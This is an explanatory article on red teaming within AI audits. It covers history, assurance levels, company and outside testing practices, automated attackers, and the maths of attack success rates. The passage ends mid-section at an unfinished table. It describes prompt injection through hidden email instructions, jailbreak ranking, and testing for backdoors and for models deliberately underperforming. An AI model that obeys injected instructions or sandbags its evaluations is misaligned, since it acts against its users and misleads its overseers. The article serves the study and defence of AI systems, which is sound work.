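# Red Teaming in AI Audits and the Publication of Its Findings

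## What is red teaming, and what part does it play in an audit?

Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail. People or programs act as adversaries, under rules agreed with the system's owner, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Armies and computer-security departments used this method for decades before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. In AI, red teaming means attacking a chatbot, a coding agent or the underlying model, for instance by coaxing it into producing something its developer has forbidden. A finding is a weakness that a red team has demonstrated during such a test.

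An audit is broader than red teaming. It is a systematic check of an organisation's claims and conduct against a standard. An auditor can run a red-team exercise or check how well the organisation ran its own.

### Where the practice comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to imitate attackers against classified computer systems. Other kinds of organisations later hired "tiger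 teams" to do much the same.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described red teaming as security experts or insiders deliberately attacking their own organisation, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and suggested that AI technologies in general would benefit from it. The idea stayed fairly obscure until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever.

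President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on 30 October 2023, officially defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", often carried out with the developer and under controlled conditions. The flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out, this definition is broader than the usual one in security because it does not strictly require an attack. When a developer announces that it has "red-teamed" a model, readers therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone tried hard to break it.

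*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the order also required certain developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests, and that it is no longer in force. In June 2026 the White House partly reversed course with a new order that provides for voluntary testing of new models and expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) linked the change to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities had alarmed officials.

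Specialists still disagree about how broad red teaming should be. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* treats it as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before the system is built, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. It argues that current practice has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) instead presents AI red teaming as a specialised branch of computer security, whose practitioners should add AI expertise. Both papers recommend that testers attack the whole product, including the ordinary software around the model.

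### Benchmark, red-team exercise, audit, incident report

All four of these produce statements about how safe an AI system is, and it is easy to take one for another. Suppose a furniture retailer puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers questions about orders, looks up delivery addresses and grants small refunds. (The retailer, the events and all the figures are invented.)

The retailer starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of 1,000 customer questions with known answers. The chatbot gets 940 right, or 94%. This score is useful for comparing the chatbot with a rival product or with last month's version, but it is an average over ordinary questions, none of which came from someone trying to steal an address. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) warn that static datasets like this can hide security vulnerabilities and failures that appear only in deployment.

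In March, five testers spend two weeks trying to do that. They work on a copy of the system with made-up customer records, since the rules forbid touching real ones. Posing as the account holder, they obtain another customer's address in 4 of 50 conversations. That is a finding, but the 8% rate does not estimate how often the chatbot leaks addresses to the public, because most customers never try and a determined thief might try 200 times. The testers were looking for the worst case, and they have shown that the failure is possible and roughly how much effort it takes. To learn how far failures extend in regular use, Schwartz and colleagues turn to field testing, which observes people using the system normally.

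The numbers mean little unless the testers defined the test beforehand. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for organisers: which artefact the team will attack, which threat model applies (who the imagined attacker is and what they can do), which vulnerability the team is looking for, and what counts as success. If the retailer's testers had counted any disclosure of a postcode as a success, they might have reported success in 15 of 50 conversations from the same two weeks.

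An auditor would start with a claim the retailer has made, such as the promise in its privacy notice that the chatbot gives an address only to the verified owner of the account. The auditor would read the red team's report, ask who decided that the repair was good enough, repeat some of the attacks, and compare the version the testers attacked with the versions customers use. The auditor would then judge the claim, and might find that it holds on the website but fails in the phone app, where engineers never installed the new filter.

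In May a man uses the app to get his former wife's new address. This is an incident, meaning an event in ordinary use, or outside the agreed bounds of a test, that harmed people, damaged or breached systems, or came close to doing so. The incident report records the date, what the chatbot disclosed and to whom, and what the retailer did about it. The testers found the same flaw in March, but it is now an incident because it has affected a real person.

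### Internal and external audits

In an internal audit, the developer's own staff review a system and its safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop the model from doing harm, such as trained refusal, filters or account bans. Ideally, the reviewers did not build the system. In an external audit, people outside the developer check its safety and security claims, with some access to non-public information.

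Internal teams can see nearly everything, but they work for the company whose claims they are checking. External teams have more credibility but usually much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. It cites groupthink in close teams and commercial pressure on safety staff to narrow a review or sign off early so that a product ships on time. The argument concerns what outsiders can reasonably believe, and an internal team may still find more flaws than an external one.

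Paid outside auditors can also have a conflict of interest. The same paper cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI auditor who hopes for another contract, or just continued access, has a similar reason to be lenient.

### Why an audit needs red teaming, and needs more than that

Some properties of a system only show when someone attacks it. A checklist can confirm that the retailer installed a filter, but someone has to try to get past the filter to learn whether it works. Computer security professionals learned this from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system and combine small weaknesses that look harmless one at a time. Brundage and Dreksler's group draw the same lesson for AI and want adversarial testing at the core of any audit that deals with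 misuse or security.

A red team can report only on what it is allowed to attack. The proposal uses the term "abstraction error" for treating one examined part as if it were the whole. For example, a company may submit its best-behaved product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or it may loosen a filter a week after the test. Parts that are safe alone may become unsafe once engineers join them into an agent that uses tools. The servers holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be poorly defended even if the public product is well defended, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

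A red team can find when safe parts combine into something unsafe, if it attacks the finished product. It will struggle to learn from outside that another model exists, and it cannot detect changes the company makes after the test ends. To discover these, an auditor needs change logs, records of computing use, internal documents and interviews with staff.

The audit also has to examine the red teaming itself. How much a team finds depends heavily on its skill, so an auditor will want to know who the testers were, how long they had and what they were not allowed to do. These facts matter most when the team found nothing, because that alone is weak evidence of safety.

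### The 2020 recommendation

In April 2020, nearly sixty researchers from universities, institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google, made an early and detailed case for making red teaming a standing duty of AI developers. Their report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), argued that companies had published plenty of ethical principles but outsiders could not tell whether they kept to them. It proposed ten ways to make developers' claims checkable. One was that organisations developing AI should run red-team exercises to explore the risks of their systems, and should share best practices and tools for doing so.

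The paper argued that developers often fail to foresee how their own systems will go wrong, and that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Few developers at the time had expertise in threat modelling. The paper therefore suggested a community of AI red teamers drawn from several organisations, which would spread the cost, let smaller companies benefit and help members recognise attacks that recur across the industry. It also warned that if everyone adopted the same methods, they would all miss the same problems and feel safe anyway. It left open how such a community would handle proprietary information.

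The report separately recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. It described auditing as a "meta-mechanism" because auditors could assess the quality of other efforts, including red teaming. The report still listed internal auditing, with some of the results published, as one possible form of auditing, while the 2026 proposal is stricter.

The report also recommended that developers share more information about incidents with a broad audience, on the grounds that companies otherwise have an incentive to report only good news. Its recommendation on red teaming is more limited, covering practices and tools but not calling for publication of what individual exercises find. Incidents and red-team findings can overlap, because the report defined an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm, which is broad enough to include some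 of what a red team provokes in a laboratory. Legal definitions of an incident differ from the report's.

### The 2026 proposal and its assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 with Miles Brundage again as first author, calls for outside auditors to verify frontier AI developers' claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Several of its authors work at organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so the case for more auditing comes partly from people who might carry it out.

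According to the proposal itself, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any user, and each assessment covered only a single point in time. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence a reader may place in the conclusion. In the table, black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box access means seeing its internals, and grey-box access lies between the two. The proposal attaches "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

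| Level | Duration and access | Part played by red teaming | Rough cost | What can still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several model versions, some internal information | Limited probing of the system's boundaries | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
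| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, sampled logs, staff interviews | Extensive, targeted attacks beyond the standard probes | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | No separate role listed; continuous monitoring carries much of the weight | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
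| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Attacks on the verification tools themselves | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal's sample conclusions illustrate the steps. An auditor at AAL-1 might write that three weeks of testing through the public programming interface found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This describes a search and its limits. At AAL-2 the auditor might write that the team had reproduced the company's internal evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. At this level the auditor also examines the company's conduct and relies less on its word.

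The authors want AAL-1 to be the minimum for frontier AI in general, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They judged AAL-1 achievable immediately, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the earliest examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They offered only tentative dates in 2027 for the two highest levels, and those dates depended on research that had not yet been funded.

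Under the proposal, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive an auditor's full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a version with sensitive passages removed. If a red team found a weakness, the people who received the full report would know about it, but the system's users and would-be attackers would not. Should the finding be published, or should it stay private while companies disclose actual incidents?

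## How does a company red-team its own system?

In-house staff ran most of the evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. An internal red-team exercise starts with a list of harms to look for and ends, if all goes well, with a repaired system that has withstood a new round of attacks. The company's choices along the way affect what its testers can find.

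### An early exercise at Anthropic

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one such exercise in unusual detail. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chose their own topics and tried to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic later released publicly.

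The workers did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. Anthropic had built four types of assistant in three sizes:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a version that wrote sixteen replies and showed the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
- a version that Anthropic had trained, by reinforcement learning, to earn high marks from that scoring model.

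The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference to the others. The version that chose among sixteen replies was the hardest to attack overall, though it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

The exercise had gaps that more attacks of the same kind would not have closed. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some filled in a template repeatedly to finish more paid tasks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. Anthropic's staff, experimenting informally, found a class of role-play attacks that the dataset lacks.

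### Choosing the harms, the attackers and the team

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from the more than 80 operations the team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. It recommends starting from the damage a system could cause and working backwards. The team begins with what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model poses far more risk when summarising patient records than when helping with short stories, and a small model that cannot read encoded text does not need testing against attacks that hide instructions in an encoding.

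The result should be a set of scenarios, each with a system, an actor, the techniques the actor uses, the weakness those techniques exploit and the impact. In one of Microsoft's examples, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox. The assistant then shows the user a malicious link, and the impact depends on what the link does, such as stealing data or installing malware. This technique is called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. The actor can also be a user with no malicious intent, and Microsoft's testers have played people who are grieving or thinking of self-harm to see how a chatbot answers them.

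Red-teaming depends on how well the company predicts harms. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the main points from its December 2024 workshop on AI testing. One was that a company's predictions about its model's effects determine whom it recruits, what they test and what it does with the results. Harms that nobody predicted therefore go untested. Giving testers a vaguer brief does not reliably solve this problem. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises and found that broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Testers who were short of time kept returning to behaviour that was easy to provoke.

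A company can recruit crowdworkers or experts to red-team its system. Crowdworkers are numerous, but usually get little time and only the access an ordinary customer has. Experts get longer, and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic's crowdworkers could ask for bomb-making instructions, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether any of them could tell if the answer would work. Majumdar and colleagues want policy and subject specialists on the team as well, because they say most employees who red-team for their company know little about linguistics, law or ethics. Language skills also matter for a product with users around the world. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals that the models had learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. It is still unknown whether this holds for languages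 with much less training text.

### Testing the model or the whole product

The team then has to decide what to attack. The bare model shows what training has achieved, while the finished product, with its filters, instructions and tools, is what a real attacker meets. Anthropic measured one part of this difference in Opus 5. It gave a large set of plainly harmful requests to the model alone, and then to the model with the standing instructions from the company's chat product. Both tests left out further safeguards, such as real-time checks, that customers' requests pass through. The model alone responded harmlessly 96.34% of the time, and with the instructions the figure was 98.54%. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 0.09% to 0.47%. (The two tests used slightly different model settings, which may account for some of the gap.)

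The kind of product a model is used in can affect its vulnerability to attack more than its safeguards do. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injections never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, they succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. CSET suggests always testing a system both with and without its safeguards to measure what they contribute.

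The usual mistake is to test the model but not the software around it. Microsoft's red team examined an application that used AI to process video and found a familiar kind of security flaw in an outdated component. The flaw could have given an attacker access to the company's internal resources, and no conversation with the model would have revealed it. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise red teams to look for old security problems as well as the new ones that language models introduce.

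The version a company tests may also differ from the one it releases. Anthropic tested Opus 5's safeguards on an earlier snapshot than the one it released. It says that its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots and that it is confident the results carry over. That is plausible, but readers have to take it on trust.

### Attacking by hand and by program

Simple attacks often suffice. Some methods calculate an effective input from the model's internal workings, but they need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. Microsoft's testers found that prompts written by hand often worked just as well, and that the best attacks combined several weaknesses across a system.

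Writing attacks by hand is slow, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft built PyRIT, a free software toolkit that produces variations on a prompt, runs attacks over several turns and scores the replies. It lets a small team test more attacks and estimate how often a failure occurs. Repeating prompts can also help find failures that involve no attacker. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

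A language model can also write the attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described how OpenAI trained one for the purpose. The attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time, in repeated rounds:

1. The training system gives the defender an ordinary task, such as a web search, and gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing (simulated) private data.
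2. The attacker may change a small part of what the defender will read, for instance a single search result. It tries out drafts on the defender, sees what happens and revises them.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Programs and other models reject it if it breaks the rules.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Training then adjusts both models.

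As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. In early trials with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders.

OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model that wrote one attack per scenario without practice, roughly matched the human competitors. GPT-Red did much better than either. However, it was writing attacks for existing scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find situations or classes of attack that it would miss. Its training also took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent main models, so most companies could not run the full method.

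*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports experiments with a cheaper attacker, the small open model Qwen3-8B. Training made it more successful, but its successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. A high success rate can therefore come from finding the same weakness repeatedly.

Human testers are still the ones who notice that a new kind of harm has become possible. Microsoft's team, for example, suspected that newer models might be unusually persuasive, so it connected one to speech software and showed that the combination could carry out a scam by voice. Testers also judge what a reply would mean in another culture, or to someone in distress. The work exposes them to a lot of disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to let testers step away and to support their mental health.

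### Deciding what counts as a success

An attack produces a transcript or a log, and someone has to decide whether it shows a failure. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to re-rate each of 1,000 conversations from their exercise. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. A success rate based on such ratings therefore depends partly on who rates the conversations.

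Automatic judges have other weaknesses. Microsoft found that language models can recognise hate speech but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where its red team calls in specialists. In the Qwen experiments, the attacking model sometimes pursued one goal while the detector scored another. Computer tasks are easier to judge because a program can check whether the attacker's code encrypted the files. But in one hacking test in the Opus 5 card, the model under evaluation also judged whether its own successes counted.

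Once the team has defined success, it can calculate an attack success rate. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate within *k* attempts is the share of targets that the attacker breaks at least once in *k* tries. A reported percentage is nearly useless unless the company specifies which rate it used.

Suppose the furniture retailer from the earlier example adds a filter, and testers now get another customer's address in 2% of conversations. If a thief tries 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one success is about 33%. With 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98%. For *k* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

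Real attempts are not independent, partly because targets differ. For example, the chatbot might never leak the addresses of 90 customers out of 100, but leak those of the other ten in 20% of conversations. The average leak rate is still 2%, but after 20 attempts on each customer the thief has about ten addresses instead of the 33 given by the formula, and further attempts gain almost nothing.

Published results show the same pattern. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs prompt-injection tests that several developers use. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from one such test, as reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. The rest come from the Opus 5 card and a newer test, so they are not comparable with the first two rows. The last column applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

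| Model | One attempt | Within *k* attempts, measured | Within *k* attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (*k* = 10) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (*k* = 100) | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% (*k* = 15) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (*k* = 15) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (*k* = 15) | 3% |

However, a person who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. Wallace and colleagues gave two attackers the same number of tries, and the one that could build on its earlier results succeeded more often than the one making independent attempts. The newer Gray Swan test uses 1,130 attacks that people had already written, so nobody adapts them to the model under test. An attacker who kept adapting might therefore succeed more often than the table suggests.

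The figures also depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another result from the same card, an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Two companies can also get very different results for the same model. OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6 and found no genuine successes, while attacks from Anthropic's newer set succeeded against the Sol version of that model in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts. Both results can be true because the attacks and counting methods differ. VentureBeat had the same difficulty comparing the 2025 system cards, where Anthropic gave the share of injections it had prevented and OpenAI gave a score for how well a model handles conflicting instructions.

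### Ranking, fixing and testing again

A company with more findings than it can fix at once has to rank them. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, Anthropic considers four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many different harmful tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak is universal if it works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic would call a universal jailbreak critical if it were also easy to find and use and the model gave attackers a lot of help. It reported no evidence of such a jailbreak for Opus 5.

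This scale focuses on attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same harmful reply is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when someone has worked to extract it, and a ranking of jailbreaks alone would not capture that difference. The ratings also depend on predictions, such as who will discover what, and it is easy to argue for lower estimates when a launch is close.

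At Microsoft, the red team identifies the risks and the product teams fix them. A fix can be an ordinary software update, as with the video application, which was also isolated from the network. Developers can also train the model on the attacks. Anthropic did this in 2022, using the workers' choices between replies to train the scoring model on what to penalise, and OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

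A model trained on red-team findings may learn to recognise those attacks and little else. To check for this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for the retest. It also held back whole areas of work, such as agentic coding, from the training. Resistance rose above 50% on all the held-back tests and reached 89% on the best. The tests were deliberately hard, but on some of them a large share of attacks evidently still worked.

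A single retest is rarely enough, because fixing one weakness can create another. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues think securing an AI system is never finished, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. The attacks used in retests also have to change. Anthropic retired one prompt-injection benchmark after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

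### Who the red team answers to

A good red team may delay a launch, and it usually works for people who want the launch to go ahead. The commercial pressure that Brundage and colleagues warned of can affect the findings even if nobody falsifies a result. Managers can leave a harm off the list of things to test, give testers five days when they asked for fifteen, insist on a stricter definition of a successful attack, or rank an awkward finding lower.

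Microsoft's division of labour is one remedy, since the engineers who built a product do not decide what is wrong with it, though they still control the repair. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests deciding how much risk is acceptable before the exercise, which makes it harder to move the threshold after an unwelcome result. Afterwards, the company should also state who will make the fixes and how it will hold them to account. Majumdar and colleagues want testers and builders to discuss failures without blame, so that people admit to bad assumptions. They accept that a company need not fix every risk, but say that red teaming is only for show if the company does not track its findings and verify the repairs.

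Publishing results would put some outside pressure on the company. However, Ganguli and colleagues observed that most organisations have "strong counter-incentives" to sharing their red teams' findings, because the findings can be embarrassing or sensitive. A company that runs the exercise through its lawyers may also try to keep the report confidential under legal privilege.

Companies also bring in outsiders to repeat part of the work. For Opus 5, Anthropic gave three firms a set of example hacking tasks that the safeguards should block. Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to transfer easily to others. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also completed none, with 150 attempts per task. This is a better check than the company's word alone, but Anthropic hired the testers, supplied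 the tasks and wrote the account of what they found.

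## How do outside red teams work, and what access do they get?

The three firms that attacked Claude Opus 5 worked on Anthropic's terms. Other outsiders have deeper access or more freedom, but rarely both. A government institute may get an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, on terms it negotiates with the developer. A university researcher with an ordinary account can attack whatever she likes and publish the result, though the company may close her account for it.

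### Who the outsiders are

The table gives the usual terms for six kinds of outside team. Individual agreements vary.

| Outside team | Who chooses the target | Who pays | Time available | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hired by the developer | The developer, with suggestions from the experts | The developer | Set by the developer, often before a launch | The developer |
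| Government institutes | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | From under a week to several months | The developer and the government |
| Independent evaluators | The developer offers a model; the evaluator picks the methods | Often the developer | Sometimes about a week | The developer, then the public if the contract allows |
| Bug bounty hunters | The developer, by setting the rules | The developer, for each accepted finding | As long as the programme runs | The developer |
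| Participants in public events | The organisers | Organisers and sponsors | Days or weeks | The organisers and the companies taking part |
| Researchers with no agreement | The researcher | The researcher's employer or funder | Until the company closes the account | Anyone the researcher chooses |

OpenAI has hired outside experts to test its major models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's method. Staff first decide which areas matter most, based on early test results and what they expect the model to be able to do, then look for people with expertise in those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 the company was more concerned about misleading pictures and bias.

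OpenAI next decides which version of the model the experts will attack and through what interface. A programming interface lets them run many prompts by script, while the consumer product shows them what customers will experience. The instructions may name specific threats or leave the experts free to explore. Each expert records findings in a set format, typically the prompt and reply, the kind of harm, and a risk rating with reasons. Finally, staff compare the findings with company policy and turn some of them into automated tests for later models.

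The experts can find things the company was not looking for. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, they discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. VentureBeat reported that sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that sixteen of their submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. But the company sets those thresholds, picks the experts and decides which findings break its policies. Ahmad and colleagues, who wrote the paper for OpenAI, accept that red teaming also needs thresholds set by outsiders. They worry, too, that experts who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

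Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have more say over how they test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability or risk. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval for what they publish.

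Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the testing that requires sensitive access. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so the public may never learn some of the results.

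Bounties and public events attract far more people but give them much less access. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta paid rewards for reports of security flaws, according to a post by eight researchers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Participants tend to look for whatever a bounty pays for. If it covers only account break-ins, nobody earns anything by showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager. Organisers of public challenges can choose broader targets, as Twitter did in 2021 with a bounty for finding bias in its algorithms.

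### What each level of access lets a team find

A tester with an ordinary account cannot easily tell why a request failed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter may have caught the request, the model may have refused, or the user interface may have cut off the answer. The model may also lack the knowledge to help. The cause matters because a new jailbreak might defeat a refusal but cannot supply missing knowledge.

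Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work. (These are separate from the AALs in the 2026 auditing proposal.)

At AL1 the team still sees only inputs and outputs, but it can compare several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The team can also turn filters on and off and read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. If the helpful-only model correctly answers a question that the ordinary version refuses, the team knows that only the safeguards prevent the ordinary version from answering. The developer also provides its standing instructions to the model, a description of the safeguards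 and brief statements about its own test results. Charnock and colleagues expect teams at this level to find mainly obvious weaknesses, because no team can try more than a tiny share of possible inputs.

AL2 adds access to some of the probabilities behind the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. A team that asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A team that can read the probabilities can calculate the rate for that reply without waiting for it to appear, but it has to know which reply to check. The team can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the team chooses), which can bring out abilities that the developer's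 safety training had hidden.

At AL3, the team can inspect and change the model's internal workings. This lets it look for backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour) and for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly in tests. Researchers have found these methods especially useful on open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried them on closed models as of January 2026.

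AL3 also includes the developer's full internal reports and transcripts, which help outside red teams check what a company claims about its own tests. When METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI told it that the evaluation's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full reports, METR could have checked this itself.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A team that can only send prompts will struggle to find a backdoor even if it has read every document, and a team with five days will not get through the documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their legal duties, says 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues include that minimum in all three of their levels. Outside evaluators had about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude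 Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. With so little time, a team mostly has to use its existing tests and may not be able to repeat one that goes wrong.

UK AISI had much longer when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards during testing, including the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI made repairs.

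UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to software fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies and further training for its filters. By OpenAI's account, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Some of the earlier weaknesses would have been much harder to find without special access. Deep access makes red teaming more efficient, but the findings are then a poorer guide to what an attacker without that access could do.

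### What access can leak

Developers have security reasons for limiting access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the security risks of different kinds of access in a matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A "high" rating means that the attack or leak would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" that the access helps considerably, and "low" that it contributes little. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they identified no risk.

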